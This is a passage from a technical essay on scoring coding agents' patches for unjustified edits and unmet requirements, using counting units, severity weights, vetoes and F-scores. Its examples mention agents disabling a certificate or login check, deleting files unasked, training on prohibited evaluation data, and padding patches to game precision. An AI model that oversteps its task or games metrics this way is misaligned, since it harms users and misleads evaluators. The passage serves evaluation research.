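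The high correlations are good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on counting a two-line block the same as a 30-line one. They are weaker evidence about the choice between lines and blocks, because the line-weighted version counts every line in a needed block as needed. Suppose again that hunks B and C in the invented patch were adjacent and formed one block. That block would count as needed, and the line-weighted score would be (8 + 32)/60, or 0.67, although only ten of the 60 lines are justified. A single-block patch also scores 1 in this version. Testing a true line count would mean dividing the blocks and rerunning the tests on the smaller pieces.

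Goel and colleagues also didn't try files, tokens or syntax-tree nodes as units of necessity. Those units could rank models differently if models overreach in different ways. For example, one agent might submit the invented patch with only the refactoring as an extra, while another adds only the certificate change and the reformatting.

| Unit | Hunks A, B and C | Hunks A, B, D and E |
|---|---|---|
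| File | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Hunk | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Line | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Token | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Node | 0.43 | 0.97 |

The agent that refactored has higher precision in files and hunks, and the other agent has higher precision in lines, tokens and nodes. Averages over hundreds of tasks would preserve this reversal if each agent had a consistent habit. The 18 models' habits were apparently similar enough that block size didn't matter much, but a model trained to improve its score in one unit might behave differently. For example, it could learn to put extra code next to the fix, which would raise its precision in blocks without changing its true precision in lines.

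### Choosing a unit for a purpose

Lines are probably the best unit for estimating how much unnecessary material a reviewer has to read, and reformatted lines should count. Hunk E doesn't change what the program does, but a reviewer still has to check that. Tokens are better for a short function with a known fix, because a whole line is too coarse when the correct repair changes one operator.

Hunks or blocks are good units for cleaning up a patch, since a program can undo each one separately and test what remains. However, when a block mixes needed and extra code, the extra code stays in the patch. Splitting blocks further would expose more of the extra code, but many of the smaller pieces wouldn't run without each other, so they would count as needed for that reason alone.

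Files are a useful unit for checking boundaries because people often state limits in terms of files, such as leaving the settings file alone, and it is easy to see whether a patch has touched one. Ogenrwot and Businge suggest using the number of files touched as an early sign of how wide an agent's change is. This count can prompt closer review, but it doesn't measure how much of the change was justified.

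Syntax trees are more reliable for filtering out cosmetic edits than for counting changes. Goel and colleagues filter out such edits to Python files by checking only whether two trees are identical, which avoids GumTree's matching errors.

Researchers can make the choice of unit matter less by publishing a list of the edits in each patch, with the file, the number of lines and tokens, and the verdict for each one. Readers could then recalculate precision in another unit. Hunk D would still not count as the worst edit in the patch under any unit, because it is only one of 60 lines and one of 201 tokens, and it counts the same as the reformatting when the unit is the hunk or the file.

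## Weighting edits and requirements by severity

No counting unit singles out the disabled certificate check as the worst edit in the invented patch. Severity weights can correct this by making some edits or requirements count for more than others. If each edit e has a weight w(e) and each requirement r has a weight v(r), then

weighted precision = Σ w(e) over justified edits / Σ w(e) over all edits

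weighted recall = Σ v(r) over satisfied requirements / Σ v(r) over all requirements

With every weight set to 1, these are ordinary precision and recall.

Suppose an evaluator gives a weight of 1 each to hunks A and B (the justified hunks) and C (the refactoring), 25 to D (the certificate check) and 0.1 to E (the reformatting). The justified hunks account for 2 of the total weight of 28.1, so precision falls from 0.40 to 2/28.1, or 0.07. Leaving out D would raise it to 2/3.1, or 0.65, while leaving out E would barely change it.

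The same weights have much less effect when the unit is the line. If each line takes its hunk's weight, only one of the 60 lines has a weight of 25, and precision falls only from 0.17 to 10/66.9, or 0.15. A weight chosen for hunks therefore can't simply be reused for another unit.

### Justified edits need weights too

The weight of 25 represents the harm that hunk D could do. Hunk A does no harm, but the formula still needs a weight for it, and the result depends heavily on the choice:

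| Weight of hunk A | Weight of hunk B | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/28.1 = 0.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 10/36.1 = 0.28 |
| 25 | 1 | 26/52.1 = 0.50 |

The last row might come from an evaluator who thinks retrying failed downloads was the main point of the request. Its precision is higher than the unweighted precision, although the patch still turns off the certificate check. Padding the patch can also still inflate precision. With the original weights, 25 more justified hunks would raise it from 0.07 to 27/53.1, or 0.51.

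A separate penalty total avoids both problems because it adds up only the weights of the unjustified edits. For the invented patch, the total is 1 + 25 + 0.1 = 26.1, and justified edits don't lower it. Similarly, *TellOnce* (2026) scores coding agents' violations of users' preferences independently of whether the agents complete the task.

However, a penalty total has no upper limit and tends to grow with the size of the task. Dividing it by the number of edits would let agents dilute it again by adding edits. Dividing by the number of requirements would avoid this, since the agent can't change the request, and would give the invented patch 26.1/3, or 8.7 points per requirement. Like a violation rate, the total has to appear next to a measure of completed work, such as recall. It is still usually a better way to include severity than weighted precision, which requires someone to put the benefit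 of one edit and the harm of another on the same scale.

### How translation researchers weight errors

Translation evaluators have used penalty totals for years. Their most common framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of an EU-funded project in 2014. Professional translators label each error with a type and a severity, and a formula turns these labels into penalty points.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that machine translation research now commonly uses. The weights in the invented patch come from the same scale.

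| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Passage too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking translation systems stably and telling them apart. The weight is therefore useful for comparing systems, but it isn't an estimate of how much more harm a major error does.

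The low weight for punctuation worked as intended. Punctuation errors made up 20.3% of all errors marked in English-to-German translations, but only 1.6% of the machine translations' penalty points. Counting only major errors ranked the systems almost the same as the full score did, so the weights of small errors hardly mattered for ranking.

Weights can matter more on other data. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) tested four sets of weights on translations of user-generated content. A correlation measuring the stability of the ranking was already low, at 0.27, when a critical error had a weight of 10. Raising only that weight to 15 or 25 reduced the correlation to about 0.05.

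### How well translators agree

Translators often disagree about individual errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues asked professional translators to review error marks that they or a colleague had made earlier. The translators left 81% to 83% of their own marks unchanged, but only 62% to 67% of a colleague's. Two translators working independently agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another only 53% to 58% of the time.

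*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports Cohen's kappa scores, which measure agreement between two raters, of 0.21 and 0.23 for two earlier sets of MQM ratings. Herbold and colleagues found much higher agreement, 0.67, when people labelled the lines of bug fixes, although the tasks and exact measures differ.

Raters agree more on totals than on single marks. Freitag and colleagues' six raters gave average penalties within roughly 20% of the mean for English to German, and within roughly 30% for Chinese to English. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) argues that disagreement over single sentences is inherent in language and that trained translators tend to agree on longer samples. Even so, Freitag and colleagues estimated that they needed 951 ratings per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English, to rank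 the systems reliably.

### What carries over to code

Evaluators of code changes could adopt most of the procedure: a short scale of severity levels with written definitions, several raters per item, and a check of whether the ranking stays the same under different weights. If severity is as hard to judge in code as in translation, a score for one patch will be unreliable, but an average over hundreds of patches may still be useful.

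A language model could also propose severities for reviewers to correct. Riley and colleagues found that starting from automatic error marks improved translators' ratings. But when they planted false marks, translators left 13% of them unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other, and one translator accepted 79%. Planting a few false severity labels among the edits would show which reviewers approve whatever the model proposes.

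The MQM denominator is harder to apply to code changes. MQM scores normally divide the penalty by the length of the source text, which the translator can't change. An agent controls the length of its patch, so the request is the closest equivalent of the source text.

A bigger difficulty is that severity depends on context. Freitag and colleagues left out the "critical" level that many versions of MQM have, because its definition often depends on context and they expected raters to apply it subjectively. In code, the critical level is the main reason to use weights, and it depends on context just as much. Turning off a certificate check is minor in a test that connects to the programmer's own computer, but serious in a program that downloads payment records. Raters therefore need to know where the program runs and what it handles.

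### Grounds for a weight

One option is to weight edits by whether they change what the program does. This separates reformatting from most other edits but distinguishes little else, since 89% of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues probed changed behaviour. A new error message and a disabled login check would both get the higher weight.

A narrower reason to weight an edit more heavily is that it affects security or permissions. A program can easily flag edits to code that handles logins, passwords or access rights, but detecting whether an edit weakens the protection is harder, because adding a check and removing one may change the same line.

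An evaluator can also weight edits by how hard they are to reverse. Deleting a file usually does little lasting damage if the project's history contains a copy, but deleting a live database and its backups may be permanent. Most edits in a patch are easy to undo before anyone merges it. After the merge, a change to a program's data format may be hard to undo because the program will already have written records in the new format.

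The last basis for weighting is review time, which can give the opposite ranking. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger changes took longer to review, so the refactoring in hunk C should weigh far more than the single line in hunk D. Combining review time and possible harm in one weight would require deciding how many minutes of a reviewer's time equal one disabled security check. It is simpler to report the number of unjustified lines as a measure of review time and keep the severity weights for possible harm.

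### Severity in evaluations of coding agents

No evaluation of coding agents from 2025 or 2026 seems to weight scope violations by severity. Lim and Neo perhaps come closest. They rate how far an agent exceeded its instructions on a scale from 1 to 10, but each rating covers a whole run rather than a single violation.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* lists the risks of each kind of misbehaviour, such as data loss for deleting a file and poor hygiene for creating one, but its average gives all 11 kinds equal weight. On its file management tasks, this produces a tie between two agent programs running GPT-5:

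| | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a file without being asked | 24.0% | 16.5% |
| Changed the body of a function unintentionally | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Failed to do the task | 26.5% | 8.5% |
| Average of all 11 rates | 11.9% | 11.9% |

If deletion were weighted 25 and the other ten kinds 1, the averages would be 20.2% for smolagents and 15.1% for OpenHands. The equally weighted average also mixes overreach with underreach, because failing to do the task is one of the 11 kinds.

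Some evaluations weight other kinds of failure by severity. *AgentX* (2026), which describes agents that improve recommender systems, combines eight factors into a code quality score. Invented attributes count for 22% of the score and syntax errors for only 6%. The three factors in the top severity class make up 58%, on the grounds that they most directly threaten reliable operation without human help. An evaluator of overreach could likewise justify weights by stating which harm they represent.

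### Must-have and optional requirements

Weighted recall is easier to justify than weighted precision because a requirement's weight means the same thing whether or not the change satisfies it. The weight represents how much the requester wants the requirement met.

Suppose the two requirements the invented patch meets are must-haves with a weight of 5 each, and the missing progress display is optional, with a weight of 1. Recall rises from 2/3 to 10/11, or 0.91. A patch that showed progress and skipped empty reports but didn't retry downloads would have a recall of 6/11, or 0.55. The person making the request is the best judge of these weights, and an evaluator should record them before seeing any patch.

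Weights can also correct the distortion caused by splitting a requirement into several items. In the login example, the evaluator could give the spaces requirement and the logging requirement a weight of 1 each, then divide each weight among that requirement's items. A change that handles every case of stray spaces but never writes to the log would then have a recall of 1/2, whether the checklist had two items or six.

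A security benchmark uses a similar formula, although its weights apply to whole test cases rather than to requirements within one request. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives medium-severity cases a weight of 1, high-severity cases 2 and critical cases 4. A model that passed three medium cases and failed one critical case would score 3/7, or 0.43, compared with 0.75 without weights. The benchmark also reports the unweighted score, so readers can see how much the weights change the result.

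With weighted recall, a change can still make up for a missed requirement by satisfying enough optional preferences. *Agent-as-a-Judge* lists optional preferences separately, so a researcher could calculate recall for the requirements alone.

### Weighting or a veto

Under a veto rule, a single severe edit makes the whole change fail. The rule requires a list of unacceptable edits but no numeric weights.

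A large weight lets a single error decide the score only when there is little else to count. The European Parliament Directorate-General for Translation's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) sets penalties of 50 for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, before any adjustment for the type of error. One critical error lowers the mark from 100 to 0 in a sample of 1,500 characters, but only to 90 in a sample of 15,000.

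Pass marks don't fully solve this problem. Lommel and colleagues give the example of a client who accepts up to 28 penalty points per 1,000 words in technical help that users write for each other. A critical error normally adds 25 points, so a 1,000-word text whose only error is critical would pass. Many translation evaluations therefore automatically fail any text with a critical error.

A veto can change which result ranks first even when violations are rare. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes 312 runs in which coding agents built prediction models. In five runs, the agents trained on labelled evaluation data, which the rules prohibited, and in five others they broke a rule about how to make predictions. These ten runs included the seven highest scores. Excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, while excluding only the five that used evaluation data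 for training lowered it to 0.8036. Which violations trigger a veto therefore matters, especially to someone who plans to use the best run.

The main weakness of a veto is that one wrong judgement can decide the result. If a reviewer mistakes a harmless edit for a severe violation 2% of the time, a change with ten harmless edits has an 18% chance of failing (1 − 0.98¹⁰, if the mistakes are independent). Large weights have a similar problem. If the ten edits each have a weight of 1 and the reviewer wrongly marks one as a violation with a weight of 25, weighted precision falls from 1 to 9/34, or 0.26. A second reviewer should therefore check every edit that the first one considers severe.

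A veto also treats a change with one severe edit the same as a change with ten, so evaluators learn little from it about whether agents that often fail are improving. It works best when the evaluator, before any agent runs, writes a short list of actions that almost nobody would permit, such as disabling a login check to make a test pass. For the remaining unjustified edits, a penalty total preserves differences in severity.

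## Whether one F-score can stand for both errors

Precision and recall, with or without severity weights, give two numbers for every change. The usual way to merge them is F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. Suppose an agent rewrites a whole program and meets every requirement, but only 2% of its edits are justified. The ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.51, but its F1 is 0.04. An agent therefore can't get a good F1 by ignoring one of the two errors.

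### Van Rijsbergen's measure and the meaning of beta

Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the score to a 1979 textbook on information retrieval by C. J. van Rijsbergen. He wanted a single measure of how well a search had worked, and defined

E = 1 − 1 / (α/precision + (1 − α)/recall), with α = 1 / (β² + 1)

A lower E is better. The general F-score is 1 − E, which simplifies to

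Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Here β is how many times as important as precision the user considers recall to be. More exactly, when recall is β times precision, a small rise in recall improves the score as much as an equal rise in precision. F1 sets β to 1. The name F seems to be an accident, because the organisers of a 1992 conference on extracting information from text apparently took the letter from a different function in van Rijsbergen's book.

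The table gives three F-scores for two changes. All of the first change's edits are justified, but it meets only half the requirements. The second change meets every requirement, but half its edits are unjustified.

| Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The two changes have the same F1 but leave the requester with different work. Someone still has to write the missing half of the first change, or find and remove the extra edits in the second. The other two columns rank the changes in opposite orders.

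### Two models with nearly the same F1

Real scores can be just as hard to tell apart. The next table gives the scores of four models on PDB-Single-Hard, the harder set of single-line bugs in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. All figures are percentages, and F1 is calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8 | 77.2 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
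| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 51.7 | 75.6 | 61.4 | 74.0 |
| Grok-Code-Fast | 54.6 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0 | 71.2 | 55.1 | 79.0 |

Grok-Code-Fast and Kimi-K2-Thinking are 1.4 points apart on F1 but 15.7 points apart on pass rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking repairs many more of the bugs, but its slightly lower precision cancels most of that advantage in F1. The gap on recall alone is 9.1 points.

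Which of the two models ranks higher also depends on β. Kimi-K2-Thinking leads 69.2 to 63.7 at β = 2, but Grok-Code-Fast leads 56.6 to 55.2 at β = 0.5. The order changes at a β of about 0.75, so someone who cares only a little more about overreach than underreach would still prefer Kimi-K2-Thinking.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking has the highest pass rate of the nine models tested on this set and the second-lowest F1. Some of that difference is a fair penalty for unnecessary edits. But its recall is nearly eight points below its pass rate, probably because the scoring program missed repairs in code that the model had restructured. If so, the same rewrite lowers F1 twice, once through precision and once through a recall that is too low.

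### Averaging before or after merging

The F1 of two averages is not the average of the F1 scores. In this invented example, two models each repair two programs.

| | Program 1: precision, recall | Program 2: precision, recall | F1 of the averages | Average of the F1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.6, 0.75 | 0.6, 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both models have an average precision of 0.6 and an average recall of 0.75. Model A's high precision on one program offsets its low precision on the other only if precision and recall are averaged across the programs before the F-score is computed.

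The average of per-program F1 scores can never exceed the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* averages precision and recall over all programs, so the 60.0 and 61.4 above are upper limits on the two models' average F1 per program. Calculating F1 for each program before averaging could erase or reverse Kimi-K2-Thinking's 1.4-point lead.

A third method adds up the counts from all the tasks and calculates one F1 from the totals, which gives large changes more influence. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* informally surveyed dozens of articles that test a classifier on several parts of a data set in turn. The F-measure was calculated in different ways across the articles, and most didn't specify which one they used. Some of the common methods can bias the results.

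### When the two denominators count different things

In a search system, F1 also measures how far two sets overlap. Precision and recall have the same numerator there, the relevant documents that the system returned, so

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score is the number of documents that are both retrieved and relevant, divided by the average size of the retrieved and relevant sets. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, identifies it as a reinvention of the Dice coefficient, an older measure of how similar two sets are.

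For a code change, precision counts edits and recall counts requirements, so there are no two sets of the same things to compare. The invented patch with five hunks shows the difference. Counted in hunks, its precision is 2/5 and its recall 2/3. Its two justified hunks happen to satisfy one requirement each, so TP is 2 for both measures, and the overlap formula gives the correct F1:

2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 3 + 1) = 0.50

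If precision is counted in lines and recall in requirements, precision is 10/60 and F1 falls to 0.27. TP in the overlap formula could then be the ten justified lines, which gives 0.28, or the two satisfied requirements, which gives 0.07. Both calculations add 50 unjustified lines to one unmet requirement, so the harmonic mean can still be computed, but it no longer measures overlap.

The patch's F1 is 0.44 when measured in files, 0.36 in tokens and 0.52 in syntax-tree nodes. It also depends on how the evaluator divides up the requirements. If the evaluator split the missing progress display into five items, recall would fall to 2/7 and the F1 in hunks would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. When precision and recall are reported separately, the choice of unit affects only precision and the list of requirements affects only recall.

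"F*: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-Measure" (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2021) addresses the complaint that F1 has no intuitive meaning by converting it to F1 / (2 − F1). In a search, this is the number of documents that are both returned and relevant, divided by the number that are either. It ranks systems in the same order as F1. But it has this meaning only when precision and recall count the same things, so it doesn't help when precision counts edits and recall counts requirements.

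An evaluator could restore the overlap by comparing the edited lines in the change with those in a reference patch. Recall would then be the share of the reference's edited lines that the change reproduces. But this measures similarity to one solution rather than the share of requirements met, so a valid fix in a different place would score lower on both precision and recall.

### Empty changes and failed ones

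An empty change has no edits, so its precision is 0/0. If it leaves at least one requirement unmet, its recall is 0, so its F1 is 0 whether the evaluator sets precision to 0 or 1. That choice still affects average precision. If an agent submits nothing on 20 of 100 tasks and has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8 on each of the others, its average recall is 0.64 under either convention, but its average precision is 0.48 if empty changes score 0 and 0.68 if they score 1.

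| Precision of an empty change | Average precision | F1 of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Left out | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Setting precision to 1 for an empty change rewards the agent for giving up, because it raises the agent's average precision above its average on the tasks it attempted. Leaving empty changes out of the average is easier to defend if the evaluator also reports how many there were.

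Sometimes the right change is an empty one, such as when a user asks for a feature the program already has. If no edit is required, an empty change has a precision and recall of 0/0. A sensible rule gives it a perfect score, but any other change has a precision of 0, whether it adds one stray comment or rewrites the program. F1 can't distinguish those two changes, although a count of unjustified edits can.

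F1 adds no information beyond precision when a study excludes patches that fail the tests and assumes that every passing patch meets all the requirements. Recall is then always 1, so F1 becomes 2 × precision / (1 + precision), which turns a precision of 0.5 into 0.67. Combining precision with the share of tasks resolved doesn't work well either, because this precision covers only the passing patches, while the share resolved covers every task.

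A better single figure is the average score over all tasks, where a failed task scores 0 and a passing patch scores its precision. This equals the resolve rate times the average precision of the passing patches. With Goel and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Verified, it is 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.64 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On DeepSWE the order reverses, with 0.50 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 5, because Gemini resolved many more tasks. The figure is easy to interpret, but a patch that meets only part of a request scores 0.

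### Which general criticisms apply to code changes

Statisticians and computer scientists have criticised the F-score for decades, mostly as a measure of classifiers. Some of their objections matter little for code changes. Powers objects that F1 ignores true negatives. This is a serious fault when both classes matter, as in a test that sorts patients into sick and healthy. In a code change, the true negatives are the code correctly left untouched, and there is so much of it that ignoring it is an advantage.

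Powers's objection about bias does apply to code changes. His example is programs that label words by part of speech. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun has 100% recall and about 90% precision for nouns. Developers found that they could raise the F-score by making their programs guess instead of using the context. A model does the equivalent for code if it rewrites the same 20 lines however many one-line bugs they contain. If the rewrite fixes every bug, its F1 is 0.10 when there is one bug and 0.33 when there are four.

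Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, make a subtler objection. Data linkage means finding records about the same person or thing in different databases. They show that F1 is also a weighted arithmetic mean, which can be written as

F1 = w × recall + (1 − w) × precision, with w = precision / (precision + recall)

The weight w depends on the system under evaluation. On PDB-Single-Hard, precision gets 53% of the weight for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 64% for GPT-5.1-Codex, whose precision is much further below its recall. Hand and Christen argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem and the user, and that using F1 in effect means judging each system by a different standard.

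The shift in weight makes the harmonic mean penalize a very low score. Van Rijsbergen defended it by arguing that a user eventually becomes unwilling to give up more precision for the same gain in recall. This seems reasonable for code, since a reviewer may tolerate a few extra lines but not a complete rewrite. The argument supports some penalty for imbalance, but it doesn't establish that the harmonic mean applies the right amount.

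Hand and Christen propose comparing linkage systems only at settings where they all produce the same number of matches, so that the F-score weights precision and recall the same way for every system. Researchers can do this by adjusting each linkage program's threshold. A coding agent has no such setting, although a prompt can limit the number of lines it may edit.

Christen, Ziyad and Nanayakkara add in *Consistently evaluating data linkage classification results* that different outcomes can produce the same F-score, so a researcher who relies on it may choose the worse system. The review by Christen and colleagues also found that many researchers give no reason for using the F-score, or say only that it is common in their field.

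### The case for one number

Some practical decisions require a single score. A leaderboard has to rank models. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each attempt, so training a model against both errors requires combining them. A team that releases a new version whenever it improves on the old one needs a rule for cases where precision rises but recall falls.

Most pairs of models on PDB-Single-Hard can be ranked without combining precision and recall into one score. The nine models form 36 pairs, and in 27 of them one model has both higher precision and higher recall, so every F-score ranks the pair the same way. In the other nine, four of which involve Grok-Code-Fast, one model has higher precision and the other has higher recall. The ranking of these pairs depends on the choice of β, and readers may prefer a different value.

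F1 has another flaw when used as a training reward. It is 0 whenever a change meets no requirement, whatever else the change does. An agent that edits nothing and an agent that deletes the user's files without doing the task would both earn 0, so the reward would give a model no reason to prefer editing nothing. A reward that subtracts a penalty for unjustified edits avoids this problem if the penalty also applies to failed attempts.

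A release threshold on F1 also allows a change's precision or recall to fall below that threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, either one could be as low as 0.67. In general, an F1 of f guarantees only that precision and recall are each at least f / (2 − f).

### Setting beta from the cost of each error

Anyone who does use an F-score can at least choose β for a reason. Daniel Berry, who studies tools for requirements engineering, proposes basing it on how much time a person loses to each kind of error. β is the average time it takes to find a correct item by hand, divided by the average time it takes to check an item that the tool returned. Finding an item by hand usually takes much longer, so β is well above 1.

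For a code change, one could compare how long it takes to add a missing requirement with how long it takes to recognise and remove an unjustified edit. If the first takes 40 minutes and the second takes 10, the ratio is 4.

It isn't obvious that β should equal this ratio. When precision and recall count the same items, the formula becomes

Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

so one missed item counts as much as β² false ones. With β = 4, an omission would count 16 times as much as an unjustified edit. To make it count four times as much, as the times suggest, β should be 2, the square root of the ratio. Van Rijsbergen's definition concerns the relative importance of recall and precision, whereas the square root concerns the relative cost of individual errors. An evaluator therefore has to specify which of the two the ratio represents.

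The harm from each kind of error can also be hard to estimate. Hand and Christen report that doctors find it very difficult to weigh the harm of missing a disease against the harm of wrongly diagnosing one, and that people in finance have the same trouble even though they can express both errors in money. For code, an average harm per unjustified edit would hide differences in severity, since disabling a certificate check could do far more harm than rewording a message.

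If someone knows how long each error takes to fix, they can add up the times. If each of the three unjustified hunks in the invented patch takes five minutes to remove and the missing progress display takes an hour to write, the total is 3 × 5 + 60 = 75 minutes. This calculation needs no β, and it can combine edits and requirements because it converts both into minutes. An F-score would add only a scale from 0 to 1.

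### Delta-chrF in the Zed editor

The code editor Zed uses an F-score to evaluate Zeta, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit based on the recent ones. The programmer doesn't write a request, so the metric compares Zeta's suggestion with an expected edit.

Syvokon, in *zeta2*, introduced the metric, delta-chrF, as an adaptation of chrF, a score that compares two texts by the short character sequences they share. It works in four steps:

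1. It takes the original text, the text after the expected edit and the text after the model's edit.
2. For every sequence of one to six characters, it counts how many copies each edit adds or removes.
3. It compares the two sets of changes. A change in both is a true positive, one that only the model made is a false positive, and one that only the expected edit contains is a false negative. Deletions count separately from additions, so failing to delete something is also an error.
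4. It calculates precision and recall for each sequence length, averages each over the six lengths, and merges the two averages into an F-score from 0 to 100.

Suppose the expected edit changes `max_tries = 3` to `max_tries = 5`, but the model writes `50`. If we compare the edits character by character, both delete a 3 and add a 5, and the model's edit also adds a 0. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. If the expected value were `50` and the model wrote `5`, precision would be 1 and recall 2/3.

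| Expected | Model's edit | Score with β = 2 | Score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5` | `50` | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| `50` | `5` | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Syvokon's first version set β to 2, which favours recall. The later version, in *metrics.rs* in Zed's source code, sets it to 0.5, which favours precision. Neither version includes a reason for its choice. One possible reason is that an unwanted suggestion interrupts a programmer, while a suggestion that is too short leaves a little more to type. The metric kept its name, but it now penalises overreach more than underreach instead of the reverse, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

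The code also handles empty edits. A model that makes no edit scores 100 if none was expected. If an edit was expected, its precision and score both count as 0.

When Syvokon added delta-chrF, the evaluation program averaged it over the test examples. But for a simpler comparison of whole lines, the program pooled the true and false positives from all examples before calculating F1. Its summary table therefore showed two F-scores that gave long edits different amounts of influence.

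Delta-chrF counts the same kind of item in precision and recall, so its F-score measures an overlap, but it treats the expected edit as the only right answer. According to Zed's *how we developed zeta2*, Zed checked the Zeta predictions that differed most from those of the larger model Zeta was learning to imitate, and found that most were reasonable alternatives. Zed therefore generated three expected edits for each example and compared Zeta's prediction with all three.

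Zed used the score to help choose between two base models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which scored 78.36, and Seed-Coder-8B, which scored 80.61. The acceptance rate in production agreed with the score, as users accepted Seed-Coder-8B's suggestions about 1% more often. For the gradual release to users, Zed relied mainly on the acceptance rate. It seems sensible to use a merged score to narrow down the candidates quickly, then base the release decision on a measure closer to what users want.

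### Reporting the pair, setting minimums or counting failures

The simplest alternative to a single F-score is to report precision and recall side by side, with the pass rate if there is one. Readers can then apply their own β, but they still can't tell from the published averages how the errors are distributed across changes. An agent with an average precision of 0.5 may make some out-of-scope edits in every change, or make only out-of-scope edits in half of them and none in the rest.

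For a release decision, a team can set a separate minimum for each measure. Requiring a precision of 70% and a recall of 80% on PDB-Single-Hard would admit only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requiring an F1 of 70% instead would also admit Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose precision is 65.8%. Separate minimums are easy to explain, and they prevent high recall from making up for low precision. However, a small difference near a minimum can decide the result. A minimum precision of 72% would exclude all nine models, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 misses it by 0.2 points, which is less than its margin of error of 0.9.

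A table of failure types keeps the most information. The one below covers 100 invented changes by each of two agents.

| Type of change | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, all edits justified | 50 | 50 |
| Complete, with unjustified edits | 0 | 50 |
| Incomplete, all edits justified | 50 | 0 |
| Incomplete, with unjustified edits | 0 | 0 |

If each of Agent A's incomplete changes has a recall of 0.5 and each of Agent B's excessive changes has a precision of 0.5, both agents have an average F1 of 0.83. But the table shows that Agent A leaves work unfinished and Agent B does too much. It can also include a separate row for severe violations, which an average would hide.

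The table is less useful for sorting whole models than for sorting single changes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* divides its nine models into four groups by their average scores. It labels Kimi-K2-Thinking and Grok-Code-Fast "weak, imprecise, but identifying", meaning that they find the faulty code but struggle to repair it precisely, and Qwen3-Coder-480B "weak but precise". Yet Kimi-K2-Thinking's pass rate of 74.0% is higher than Qwen3-Coder-480B's 70.3% and far above Grok-Code-Fast's 58.3%. Like F1, the shared label hides the difference between Kimi-K2-Thinking and Grok-Code-Fast, which counting the types of individual repairs would reveal.
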